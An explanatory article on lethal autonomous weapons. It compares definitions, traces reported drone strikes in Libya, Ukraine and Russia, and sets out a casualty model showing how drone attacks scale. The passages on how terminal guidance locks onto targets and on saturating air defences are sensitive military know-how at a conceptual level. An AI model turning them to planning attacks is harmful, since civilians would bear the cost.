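# Autonomous weapons: mass casualties, unintended war and the loss of human control

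## What is an autonomous weapon, and what exactly is feared?

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, uses sensor data to select and attack targets without anyone approving each attack. Campaigners and newspapers often call such weapons killer robots, and diplomats call them lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. Their shape and size don't matter. A fixed gun at a border post can be an autonomous weapon, while a large armed drone is not one if a remote pilot makes every decision to fire. As Anews notes in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the person operating an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where.

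### The steps of an attack

An attack can be divided into six steps. Suppose a tank is hidden in a wood. A person or machine has to search the wood with a camera or radar, detect a warm, boxy object under the trees, and identify it as an enemy tank rather than a tractor. The remaining steps are to select this tank as the target, fire at it, and assess the damage.

| Step | Remotely flown drone | Semi-autonomous weapon | Supervised autonomous weapon | Fully autonomous weapon |
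|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Pilot steers the camera | Pilot or software | Software | Software |
| Detect | Pilot spots the object | Often software | Software | Software |
| Identify | Pilot or colleagues | Software may suggest an answer | Software, with a person watching | Software |
| Select | Person | Person | Software, though a person can veto | Software |
| Fire | Person | Person gives the order; software may time the shot and steer | Software, unless a person stops it | Software |
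| Assess | Person, through the camera | Person, if the video link holds | Person, software or both | Software, or a person afterwards |

The difference between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is who selects the targets. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) lets a semi-autonomous weapon acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and steer itself over the last stretch to the target, which is called terminal guidance, provided that the operator decides which targets to attack. So when a manufacturer advertises a drone with AI targeting, that may only mean terminal guidance towards something a person has already picked. A loitering munition, which flies over an area and waits before diving on a target, can be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on whether a person or the weapon picks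 the target. A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or plans to people. It attacks nothing itself, so it isn't a weapon in this sense.

Many writers put the same distinctions in terms of a loop. A human in the loop must approve each attack, a human on the loop can veto it, and a human out of the loop has no part in it after activation. The Defense Department counts a weapon with a human on the loop as autonomous too, since it can attack without further input. The veto's effectiveness varies a lot. *Warfare* (2026), a short encyclopedia entry, describes a sentry gun that shoots at any moving object in its area unless a commander switches it off. The entry classes the gun, the US Navy's Phalanx system and Israel's Iron Dome as out of the loop because people monitor and react so much less well than the machine does. Others would call all of these supervised. Automation bias,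 the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can also make a human in the loop less of a safeguard than the table suggests.

### Three definitions and one missile

Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further ..." The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that safeguards the laws of war, has defined it similarly since 2021, as a weapon that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. On the ICRC's account, a person switches the weapon on, but the strike is triggered when sensor readings match a general description of a target, called a "target profile".

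The newest definition comes from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In September 2026 its expert group agreed by consensus on a non-binding text. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the previous December, described one or more weapons, working as a single unit with other technology, that can identify, select and attack a target. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report on the agreed version, similarly describes one or more weapons that can together identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, an earlier draft explained that a system able to kill still counts as a "lethal" autonomous weapon when someone uses it only to destroy objects.

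The three look nearly interchangeable, but they give different results when it is unclear whether the crew or the weapon selected the target. For example, a crew spots a particular column of five enemy tanks behind a ridge and fires a missile at it. The missile's seeker switches on only after the missile has crossed the ridge, and it locks on to whichever tank it detects first.

For the Defense Department, the crew selected the target. The department gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example of a "specific target group", and it classes a missile that locks on after launch as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view. On the most natural reading of the ICRC's wording, the missile selected the target, because the crew never chose an individual tank and a sensor match determined which one was hit.

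The CCW text seems to support arguments both for and against including the missile. Before the text was adopted, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained for the record how the group understood it, according to a United Nations transcript made by speech recognition. He told delegates that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", not on the purpose it was designed for. That would include the missile, since it can lock on to another vehicle that has driven into the same spot. But he also distinguished a "specific group of targets", such as a formation the attackers had identified, from a class of targets within which the system makes its own choice. He said that only a system used against a class is certain to remain within the definition, which would appear to exclude the missile. He asked delegates to read the passages together, but that doesn't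 obviously settle the question.

If the crew instead sends a weapon to destroy any tank of a certain model within ten kilometres, the disagreement disappears and the weapon counts as autonomous. The Defense Department states that a model of tank is not a specific target group, and the chair's explanation and the ICRC's target profile lead to the same classification. The dispute is therefore fairly narrow, though it covers a type of missile that armies have owned for decades.

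Mines are hard to classify for a different reason. A landmine goes off when something presses on it, with no operator involved, so it fits the bare functional definition fairly well. But the Defense Department excludes mines from its directive, and the CCW has a separate protocol for them.

Campaigners sometimes use a much narrower definition. *An introduction to the issue of Autonomous Weapons* (Jones, 2021), written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, restricts the term to weapons that use AI to identify, select and kill human targets. This excludes a gun that shoots down missiles, which the Pentagon counts as autonomous. Readers therefore need to know which definition a writer is using to assess a claim that autonomous weapons are "already here" or still years off.

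### What AI adds

An autonomous weapon doesn't need AI. An engineer can write the target profile as a rule, such as firing at any object on the radar that is closing on the ship faster than a given speed. A sentry gun that shoots at anything moving in its area needs an even simpler rule. Directive 3000.09 attaches extra requirements to "systems incorporating AI capabilities", which suggests that not every system it covers has them.

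Machine learning replaces the written rule with a learned one. Engineers collect many labelled images, of tanks and of things that aren't tanks, and a training program adjusts the software's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. The software can then recognise things that nobody could write a rule for, such as a launcher under camouflage netting or a particular person's face. But nobody can read the learned rule, so engineers can't say in advance what will set the weapon off by mistake, as they can with a speed threshold (a friendly jet on the wrong heading, for example). Testers can only try a sample of scenes and hope that the battlefield resembles them.

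Autonomous weapons are somewhat unpredictable even without AI, because what they hit depends on what happens to come within range of their sensors. The ICRC, in a statement reported in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, contrasts them with a bullet, which follows a distinct and predictable path. Learned software adds a second unknown, which is how the weapon will classify what it detects. The Future of Life Institute's *10 reasons why autonomous weapons must be stopped* describes the weapons as unpredictable by design, to keep them ahead of enemy systems. This seems to confuse being unpredictable to the enemy with being unpredictable to one's own side. A designer may want to stop the enemy from guessing a drone's flight path, but a commander gains nothing from being unable to predict which targets it will choose.

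### The warning and the open letter

The same institute's explainer *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* describes autonomous weapons as AI systems programmed to kill, and warns that they could easily cause mass casualties in the hands of the wrong person. An AI arms race could also inadvertently lead to an AI war with mass casualties. The weapons' makers would design them to be extremely difficult to turn off, so that the enemy could not thwart them, and humans could plausibly lose control of the situation as a result. According to the explainer, the risk exists even with narrow AI, meaning software that is good at one kind of task, but grows as AI becomes more intelligent and autonomous.

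Part of this had already appeared in the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced that July at a conference in Buenos Aires. The institute's announcement, *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015), reported signatures from over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people; the total has since passed 34,000. The letter gives the example of an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet set criteria. It excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, because humans make all their targeting decisions.

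The signatories argue that if any major military power pushes ahead with autonomous weapons, an arms race is "virtually inevitable". Unlike nuclear weapons, these weapons need no costly or rare raw materials, so the signatories predict that every significant power will be able to mass-produce them cheaply and that they will become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", after the cheap Soviet rifle that spread around the world. They also predict that the weapons will eventually reach the black market, and then terrorists, dictators and warlords bent on ethnic cleansing. The letter ends by calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Diplomats have long used the phrase "meaningful human control", but its meaning is still contested. Roughly, it requires that a person understand, foresee and be able to limit what a weapon does.

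The Kalashnikov comparison works well for the spread of a weapon but less well for mass killing in a single attack. Every Kalashnikov needs a person to carry it, whereas the mass killing feared in the letter depends on one person being able to set off a great many weapons at once. The explainer added two dangers that are not in the letter, weapons that are hard to switch off and a war that starts by accident.

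### Four claims, and what each one needs

The explainer's passage reads as a single thought, but it holds four separate claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

The claim that autonomous weapons could cause mass casualties in the wrong hands rests largely on the labour they save. Attacking with ten thousand remotely flown drones at the same time takes close to ten thousand pilots, while a small team might be enough for ten thousand autonomous ones. The 2017 short film *Slaughterbots* dramatised this scenario. The drones wouldn't have to coordinate with one another as a swarm; each could work alone. For the claim to hold, somebody who wants to kill on that scale must be able to get the weapons in bulk, and the weapons must reliably find and kill people in a real city, despite any defences. They must also offer a killer something that bombs, guns and ordinary drones don't,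 or they would add little to the existing danger.

An unintended war requires two steps. First, competition must push states into fielding weapons with less human control than they would choose if they had no rival. Second, those weapons must do something, such as firing on a misidentified aircraft, that the other side mistakes for a deliberate attack and answers before the two governments can sort it out. Strategists call this inadvertent escalation, where a side's actions widen a conflict it did not mean to widen. People often argue for only one of these steps, but evidence for one does not establish the other, because an arms race can run for decades without a war and governments can choose not to retaliate after an accident.

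The claim that people may be unable to switch these weapons off starts from a real design problem. An enemy will try to jam the radio link or send a fake order to stand down. A weapon that keeps attacking after it loses contact with its operator, and ignores any order it can't authenticate, is harder for the enemy to stop and may be harder for its owner to stop too. But militaries have reasons to want an off switch, and American policy requires one. Directive 3000.09 requires clear procedures to deactivate a system, and requires weapons that can't finish an attack within the intended time and area to break it off or go back to the operator. It also requires anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity, which are in tension with those requirements. For the claim to hold, designers would have to put continuing the attack ahead of being able to stop it, and the weapons would need enough fuel and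 ammunition for that to matter. A drone that nobody can recall for the last twenty minutes of its battery life may kill the wrong people, but that is a much smaller failure than humans losing control of a war.

The claim that the danger grows with the AI's capability holds only if improvements in AI add more harm than they prevent. Better recognition could reduce strikes on ambulances, but it could also give a murderer a more dependable tool or persuade generals to hand over more decisions to the AI. Whether the harm or the benefit is larger may well differ among the other three claims.

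### The camps

The largest camp wants a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counts 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations on a legally binding instrument, and the ICRC and the coalition Stop Killer Robots also want binding rules. A second camp wants responsible use under existing law. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* places the United States and Russia in this camp and reports that both prefer national guidelines. At a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and said the weapons had "big advantages". A looser group of sceptics thinks the catastrophic claims are overblown. *Warfare* comes close to this view when it dismisses questions about machines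 acting of their own accord as unnecessary for now, since today's weapons are still tools that somebody switches on.

These camps are largely arguing about different things. The case for a treaty rests mostly on protecting civilians in ordinary wars, on who is responsible for a wrongful death, and on the idea that no machine should choose a human being to kill. In a working paper for the September session, the ICRC (2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly, and limiting other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature. Someone could reject all four of the institute's claims and still support these recommendations.

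## How much do weapons already decide for themselves?

Some weapons have selected their own targets for more than forty years. Around 1980 the US Navy began fitting its ships with the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun. In automatic mode it fires at anything that moves like an incoming missile. Sailors can stop it, so this is supervised autonomy. The American Patriot, a ground-based system that launches missiles at aircraft and missiles, also has an automatic mode. Patriot batteries shot down allied jets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Armed forces accept the risk because an incoming missile leaves a crew only seconds to react and few other things in the sky fly like one.

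The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition from around 1990, attacks without human supervision. Its crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences, and it circles there, listening for radar signals. When a signal matches one in its library of enemy radars, it dives at the source. The crew doesn't choose the individual radar and may not have known it was there, so the Harpy meets both the Pentagon's and the Red Cross's definitions of a fully autonomous weapon. Very few civilian objects transmit signals like those of an air-defence radar, so the Harpy is unlikely to attack one by mistake, but it can't check whether the radar is next to a hospital.

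Nobody seriously disputes what these older weapons do. The arguments are about weapons that pick out people and vehicles on the ground, where one camera may show soldiers, civilians, tanks and tractors together.

### Libya, 2020

The first famous claim that an autonomous weapon had hunted people came from a UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which reported to the Security Council in March 2021. The panel described how the Tripoli government's forces, with Turkish support, had driven back General Khalifa Haftar's army in 2020. ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes the panel as saying that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down Haftar's supply convoys and retreating soldiers. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. The panel wrote that these systems had been programmed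 to attack without a data link to an operator, which gave them "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

The panel did not write that a robot had killed someone on its own initiative, though many newspapers took its report to mean that. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the experts never stated for certain that such systems killed anyone. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) agrees but adds that the experts implied it. A second paragraph of the UN report, noted in commentary reprinted by the ICRC, mentions "significant casualties" among Haftar's men but attributes them to the uncrewed aircraft and the autonomous weapons together.

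It is also unclear whether a Kargu-2 chose its own target. The "or" in the panel's sentence leaves open the possibility that remotely piloted aircraft carried out every attack on the convoys. The remark about the data link describes how somebody programmed the weapon, not what it did on a particular day. The word "find" suggests that the weapon could search for targets itself, but operators can also fly the Kargu-2 by hand, and a drone that needs no link during its final dive may be heading for a target its pilot picked a moment earlier. Libya is therefore a possible case of full autonomy, but the evidence is weak.

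### How terminal guidance works, and why it spread

Most of the AI in the drones that Russia and Ukraine have used since 2022 only steers the drone to a target that a person has chosen. The typical attack drone at the front is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small explosive aircraft that a pilot steers through live video. With terminal guidance, the pilot finds a target and marks it on the screen. The software stores what that patch of the image looks like, searches for the best match in each new frame, and measures how far the match is from the point the drone is heading for. It then adjusts the motors to close the gap, and repeats this many times a second until the drone hits.

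VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes one such strike. A Russian drone crew had moved into abandoned warehouses near the border village of Borysivka, and two Ukrainian pilots had lost ordinary drones to jamming on the way there. A third pilot flew a Bumblebee, a quadcopter with terminal guidance. His navigator confirmed the building by comparing the video with a digital map. The pilot then locked on and flipped a switch to hand control to the drone. The Bumblebee lost contact as it neared the ground, but it kept the warehouse in its frame and exploded against the outer wall. A second drone filmed the hit, but it is unknown whether anyone inside was hurt.

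Jamming explains most of the technique's appeal. A jammer floods the frequencies that carry the pilot's commands and the drone's video, and it is most effective near the target, where it is often close and the pilot is far away. Hills and buildings also block the signal as a drone descends. The link therefore tends to fail in the last seconds, when the pilot needs it. A drone that has already locked on no longer needs the link. Other remedies exist, such as the fibre-optic cable that a drone unreels behind it, which Russia was first to use at scale. But according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law sells a bolt-on guidance module from $150, which the firm says adds only 10 to 20 percent to a drone's price.

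The software handles only the final 100 to 1,000 metres of the attack, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*, which reports on a March 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers that distance in about 4 to 36 seconds. These drones are semi-autonomous because a person has chosen the target.

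Interceptor drones, which ram other drones in the air, are closer to attacking without human approval. Ukraine uses them against the Shahed, a long-range attack drone of Iranian design. The Lowdown Blog (2026) describes an interceptor from the start-up MaXon that identifies the Shahed and homes in on it without help, but only after an operator has selected the target and authorised the attack. Another maker, SkyFall, says it is testing interceptors that launch automatically once radar detects an attack. These would work on the same principle as the Phalanx, with the same excuse that little else in the sky resembles the target.

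### Hit rates and production numbers

The most quoted figure comes from the CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. She wrote that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. She also called this a three- or fourfold improvement, which fits only if the drones started near 20 percent. A rise from 10 to 70 percent would be sevenfold. The Fourth Law claims that its module multiplies hits by two to five, but the company has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells the module. All these figures also depend on jamming, weather and the pilot, so it is much better established that autonomous navigation raises hit rates than by how much.

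Ukraine's defence ministry and its technology agency Brave1 ran a more controlled trial in September 2026. According to Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* (2026), they asked seven companies to fly a drone two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres, and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Two hits in three attempts counted as a pass, and six companies passed. This is a loose test of reliability, because a drone that hit only half the time would still pass half the time. The article doesn't mention any jamming.

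Production is harder to estimate. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that Ukraine had bought about 10,000 AI-guided drones, or half a percent of its drone purchases, though she cautioned that the real total might be much higher. She thought the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, which would have meant about a million. Ukraine probably fell well short of that. At the start of 2026, VTC News reported that drones under full human control still caused most casualties, and that May the New York Times reporter Andrew Kramer, in *Enter the killer robots*, called the use of AI in Ukraine's weapons "still in its infancy". The defence ministry now says that hits with AI guidance have risen tenfold since January, but its announcement gives no starting figure, so the increase doesn't show how many such hits there are.

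### Weapons that may have picked their own targets

Claims of full autonomy in the war in Ukraine go back to 2023, when press reports described Ukrainian drones that found and struck vehicles without human help. The boldest claim came in June 2026, when Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told journalists that a military unit had sent ten quadcopters to the front near Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. Tyson (2026), in *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* (2026), relaying an article in New Scientist, reports that the drones flew three to five kilometres and then switched to a "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets and attacked them. They had no radio link and sent back no video.

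If that account is accurate, the drones were fully autonomous weapons aimed at people. But the only evidence is the word of Kokhanovskyy, who supplied the technology and did not oversee the test. Nobody recorded the attacks. Piloted drones flew over afterwards and found what he called a couple of soldiers and a truck. The unit inferred that the quadcopters had killed the soldiers, though many other weapons were killing soldiers in the same area. Kokhanovskyy said the test led to no wider use. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the account and officially bars AI from the last stage of an attack. The government also buys terminal guidance, so the ban presumably concerns the choice of target.

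Ukraine has continued testing. In *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026), Mykhailo Fedorov, the country's defence minister until July 2026, said that Ukraine had struck occupied Crimea with a drone that chooses targets without a radio connection, and that nobody was mass-producing it yet. A former minister's account is better evidence than a manufacturer's claim, but Fedorov also named the drone among the weapons he might like to work on in the private sector.

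Ukrainian military intelligence says that a Russian drone called the V2U uses an Nvidia minicomputer to navigate and select targets. It finds its way without GPS by comparing its camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. Outside analysts seem unsure how autonomous the drone is. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Bondar and Matt Mande, states that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has come closest with the V2U, but later says that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems".

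The best-documented case is a strike on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. About six small Russian drones flew towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. One hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists why the investigators who spoke to the New York Times believe no pilot was involved. The drones had cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator, and none was transmitting. They carried Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said the computer from the fatal strike was unencrypted, so specialists could read its terrain images and the code showing what kinds of object it had learned to attack, probably including propane tanks.

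This evidence is much stronger than anything from Libya or Chasiv Yar, but the officials who read the code belong to one side of the war. The Times reporters saw and photographed the wreckage of two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed that the pictures showed its product. But the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people doesn't appear in their article.

It is also unclear whether the software chose the target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that operators had sent the drone to one specific petrol station, where it picked an object. If the station was the target and the propane tanks were only the best place to hit it, the case resembles the missile behind the ridge, which the Pentagon would call semi-autonomous. If the operators meant "go to this area and attack any propane tank", the drone was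 fully autonomous. Hindustan Times takes the second view, writing that nobody had designated a target. On either reading, the drone was aiming at the petrol station and failed to get round a building; the software did not mistake the three civilians for something else.

Operation Spiderweb is a borderline case too. In June 2025 Ukraine hid drones in trucks, drove them close to Russian air bases and, by its own count, hit 41 aircraft. According to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль* (2026), Ukraine later said that some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads triggered automatically when they detected targets. Planners had chosen the bases and routes, so most of the operation was no more than semi-autonomous, but a warhead that would go off at any parked bomber is closer to autonomy. This account rests on Ukraine's own statements,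 and the count of 41 aircraft covers the whole operation, not just the drones that lost their signal.

Ukraine flies the Hornet, an American-made drone, against supply trucks far behind the front, and even informed people contradict one another about how autonomous it is. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) reports that Nick Brown of the defence publisher Janes told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of them towards a rough area over 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto military targets as they find them, which would be full autonomy. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, describes less autonomy in the UNIAN article. He says that the operator stays connected through a Starlink satellite terminal, and that target lock takes over when a steep dive breaks the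 connection. He thinks every system now on the battlefield has a person in the loop to a large extent.

The Russian engineer Dmitry Kuzyakin has given two accounts. In July 2026 he told state television that the Hornet's makers had left the choice of target entirely to program code, so it might hit a bus full of children (Фещук, 2026, *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet*). By October he was calling the Hornet's "smart AI" a myth and describing preset algorithms for navigation and recognition (Lenta.ru, 2026, *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли*). Both accounts could be true, since a preset algorithm can select a target. Zhluktenko is closest to the weapon in use, so his version deserves the most weight, but the Hornet may have more than one mode.

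### Swarms and the war with Iran

Reporters often call any large group of drones a swarm, but the Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, uses the word only for drones that exchange information, divide up tasks, avoid colliding and recognise targets. By that definition, neither of the best-known groups in Ukraine looks like a swarm. The drones over Zaporizhzhia were not transmitting, so they could hardly have coordinated by radio, and Kokhanovskyy described ten quadcopters that each attacked whatever it detected. In January 2026 Chinese state television showed one soldier controlling more than 200 fixed-wing drones that could supposedly plan new flight paths when jammed. Nobody has independently verified this, according to Hindustan Times, and planning a flight path is different from choosing a target.

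Little is publicly known about autonomy in the 2026 war with Iran. Small Wars Journal mentions AI-assisted targeting there and explains that, in current American concepts of operation, AI may help detect, identify or rank targets while a person decides whether to attack. This describes a decision-support system, but it is an account of how the United States intends to fight, which is weaker evidence than a record of what crews did.

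### Why outsiders can rarely tell

A video of a drone diving into a lorry would look much the same whether the pilot steered it all the way down, locked on and let the drone guide itself from there, or never saw the lorry at all. Hindustan Times points out that a drone with terminal guidance and one that picks its own target can have the same body, camera and computer. They differ in their software and in whether a person made the final choice.

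Wreckage is weak evidence of whether a drone chose its own target. A missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was flying the drone at the end, but a drone flying to coordinates an officer entered doesn't need an antenna either. An intact antenna doesn't prove that a person chose the target, because software can choose it while a pilot only watches. A powerful minicomputer might only be there for navigation. The code and the instructions for that particular flight are more useful, but an explosion can destroy them and ordinary encryption can make them unreadable. Even readable code mainly shows which targets a weapon could choose. To find out what instructions it had that day, an investigator needs the mission file or the operators.

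A manufacturer may exaggerate a drone's independence to sell it, a government may play it down to avoid criticism, and the enemy may play it up. According to Small Wars Journal, weapons without a data link also leave few operator logs or video feeds, which makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny. If the module in Zaporizhzhia had been encrypted, the evidence of autonomy would have come mostly from the absence of antennas. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to the true number, which could be higher or lower.

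### Is the software the weapon?

In *Defining Autonomy*, Bondar and Mande argue for examining the software that links sensors to strikes rather than the drone, because the choice of target is moving into that software. It gathers video and intelligence reports, assigns targets and keeps track of every drone. Ukraine's version, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers, and Russia is building an equivalent called Svod. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. Bondar and Mande want the new version to cover "any agent", in a munition or running as software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

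Suppose a program scans the feeds from 200 cameras, classifies forty vehicles as enemy trucks, and sends one drone to each. Each drone only flies to the target it was given, and the program carries no explosives. An inspector who examined the drones one at a time would find no autonomous weapon, even though no person chose any of the targets. The directive's test concerns who selects and engages the target, so applying it only to the drones seems arbitrary.

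One objection is that this stretches the word "weapon" too far. Bondar and Mande write that any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill would fall under the directive, omitting the condition about human intervention. Taken literally, this covers a program that sorts drone footage, and perhaps one that schedules ammunition deliveries. It would also count decision-support systems as weapons, including Israel's Lavender, which reportedly proposes people as targets for officers to approve. Reviewers who had to treat much of an army's software as weaponry would have less time for the dangerous systems. The paper's account of current practice also suggests that the problem lies mostly in the future, since a single FPV strike still takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack.

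The objection works against the broad sentence but not against the formal definition, which keeps the condition. Even the formal definition may go further than it needs to, because the text that the CCW's expert group agreed in September 2026 already describes weapons and other technology operating together. The program and its forty drones could therefore count as one autonomous weapon without the program being called a weapon by itself. If an officer has to approve each of the forty trucks, the same equipment is semi-autonomous, and the difference may be a single software setting.

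## Could autonomous weapons kill thousands of people in one attack?

A program that can send forty drones at forty trucks could in principle send ten thousand drones at ten thousand people. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who helped announce the 2015 open letter, based the best-known warning about mass killing on this point. If the drones pick their own targets, an attacker doesn't need a pilot for each one, so the size of the attack depends on money rather than manpower. Enough small weapons could then add up to a weapon of mass destruction (WMD).

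Russell and three colleagues made this argument in January 2018, in a magazine article excerpted in *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018). They wrote that "essentially unlimited numbers can be launched by a small number of people" and called this an "inescapable logical consequence of autonomy". Campaigners had already called autonomous weapons weapons of mass destruction without making this argument. Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2015) was mainly about the risks that the weapons would fail to tell civilians from soldiers, be hacked, or start and escalate wars by themselves. Russell (2022) came to see the early focus on accidental targeting as "a strategic mistake", and his own argument is about weapons that hit the people they are meant to kill.

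"Inescapable" is too strong, because pilots are only part of the labour. A single first-person-view strike in Ukraine takes three to six people, and people would still have to build, transport, charge and launch ten thousand drones. Attackers have also long been able to hit buildings without a pilot for each weapon. A Shahed, for example, flies to coordinates that its crew entered before launch. Autonomy adds the ability to attack people who move around and whose positions nobody knew at launch. The scaling argument therefore depends on how well the weapons can find and hit those people, and on how many of the weapons reach the target area.

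### The arithmetic

A simple model of an attack multiplies four numbers:

deaths = number launched × share that arrive × share of those that find and hit a person × share of hits that kill

Suppose an attacker launches 10,000 drones. If 30 percent arrive, half of those find and hit someone, and half of the hits are fatal, the attack kills 10,000 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 750 people. These values are only illustrative, but the arrival share is plausible. Choussat (2026), who expects drones to become a new class of WMD, writes that 75 percent of some types never reach their targets. With the illustrative values, killing 1,000 people would take about 13,000 drones, and killing 3,000 would take 40,000.

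| Change to the example | Launched | Arrive | Find and hit | Kill | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 750 |
| Every hit kills | 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1,500 |
| Every arriving drone hits someone | 10,000 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1,500 |
| Every drone arrives | 10,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2,500 |
| Nothing ever fails | 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Ten times as many drones | 100,000 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7,500 |
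| Strong defences | 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 200 |

Doubling any one of the four numbers doubles the deaths, but the numbers differ in how far they can change. The three shares can't exceed one, and raising them all to one would make the toll only about 13 times higher. The number launched has no such ceiling, so it matters most for how bad an attack could get, as Russell says. The arrival share matters most for reducing the toll, because defenders can do the most about it.

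The two also affect each other. Suppose the defenders can stop 7,000 drones before they run out of ammunition or time. If 10,000 drones attack, 3,000 get through and 750 people die. If 20,000 attack, 13,000 get through and 3,250 people die, so twice as many drones cause more than four times as many deaths. Overwhelming a defence like this is called saturation. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes it as a reason for the interest in swarming drones, but adds that swarming technology is not yet fully mature.

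The formula also assumes that no two drones hit the same person. In the example, 1,500 drones each find and hit someone. If they pick at random from a crowd of 1,500, some people are hit several times and others not at all, and the expected death toll falls from 750 to about 590. In a crowd of 15,000, it falls only to about 730. Coordination between the drones would avoid these repeated hits. But a bigger warhead can kill several people at once, so the last factor can be greater than one.

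A more serious weakness is that 750 is an average, and the actual toll could be far from it. If each drone succeeded or failed independently, the toll would nearly always fall between 700 and 800. But ten thousand identical drones run the same software and fly through the same weather and jamming, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the defence is equally likely to let 5 percent or 55 percent of the drones through. The average is still 750, but the attack kills either 125 people or 1,375.

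### What large drone attacks have done

Russia's raid on Ukraine on the night of 6 September 2025, the largest of the war up to then, is the closest thing to a test of launching drones in bulk without pilots. According to the Ukrainian air force, Russia launched 810 drones, including decoys, and 13 missiles, and the defenders stopped 747 of the drones. About 8 percent of the drones got through, and the table's last row is based on that rate. At least four people died.

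The low toll is good evidence about defences but weak evidence about how often autonomous weapons can find and hit people, because the drones were flying to fixed places and many Ukrainians were in shelters. Missiles often kill more people than drones in such raids. That November, cruise missiles hit apartment blocks in the city of Ternopil and killed more than 30 people.

A small drone attack can kill far more people than a large one. In December 2025, drones struck a kindergarten and a hospital in the Sudanese town of Kalogi, killing 114 people, according to the World Health Organization. The death toll was far higher than in the raid of 810 drones, apparently because the drones in Kalogi hit crowded places with little defence. Nobody has shown that these drones chose their own targets.

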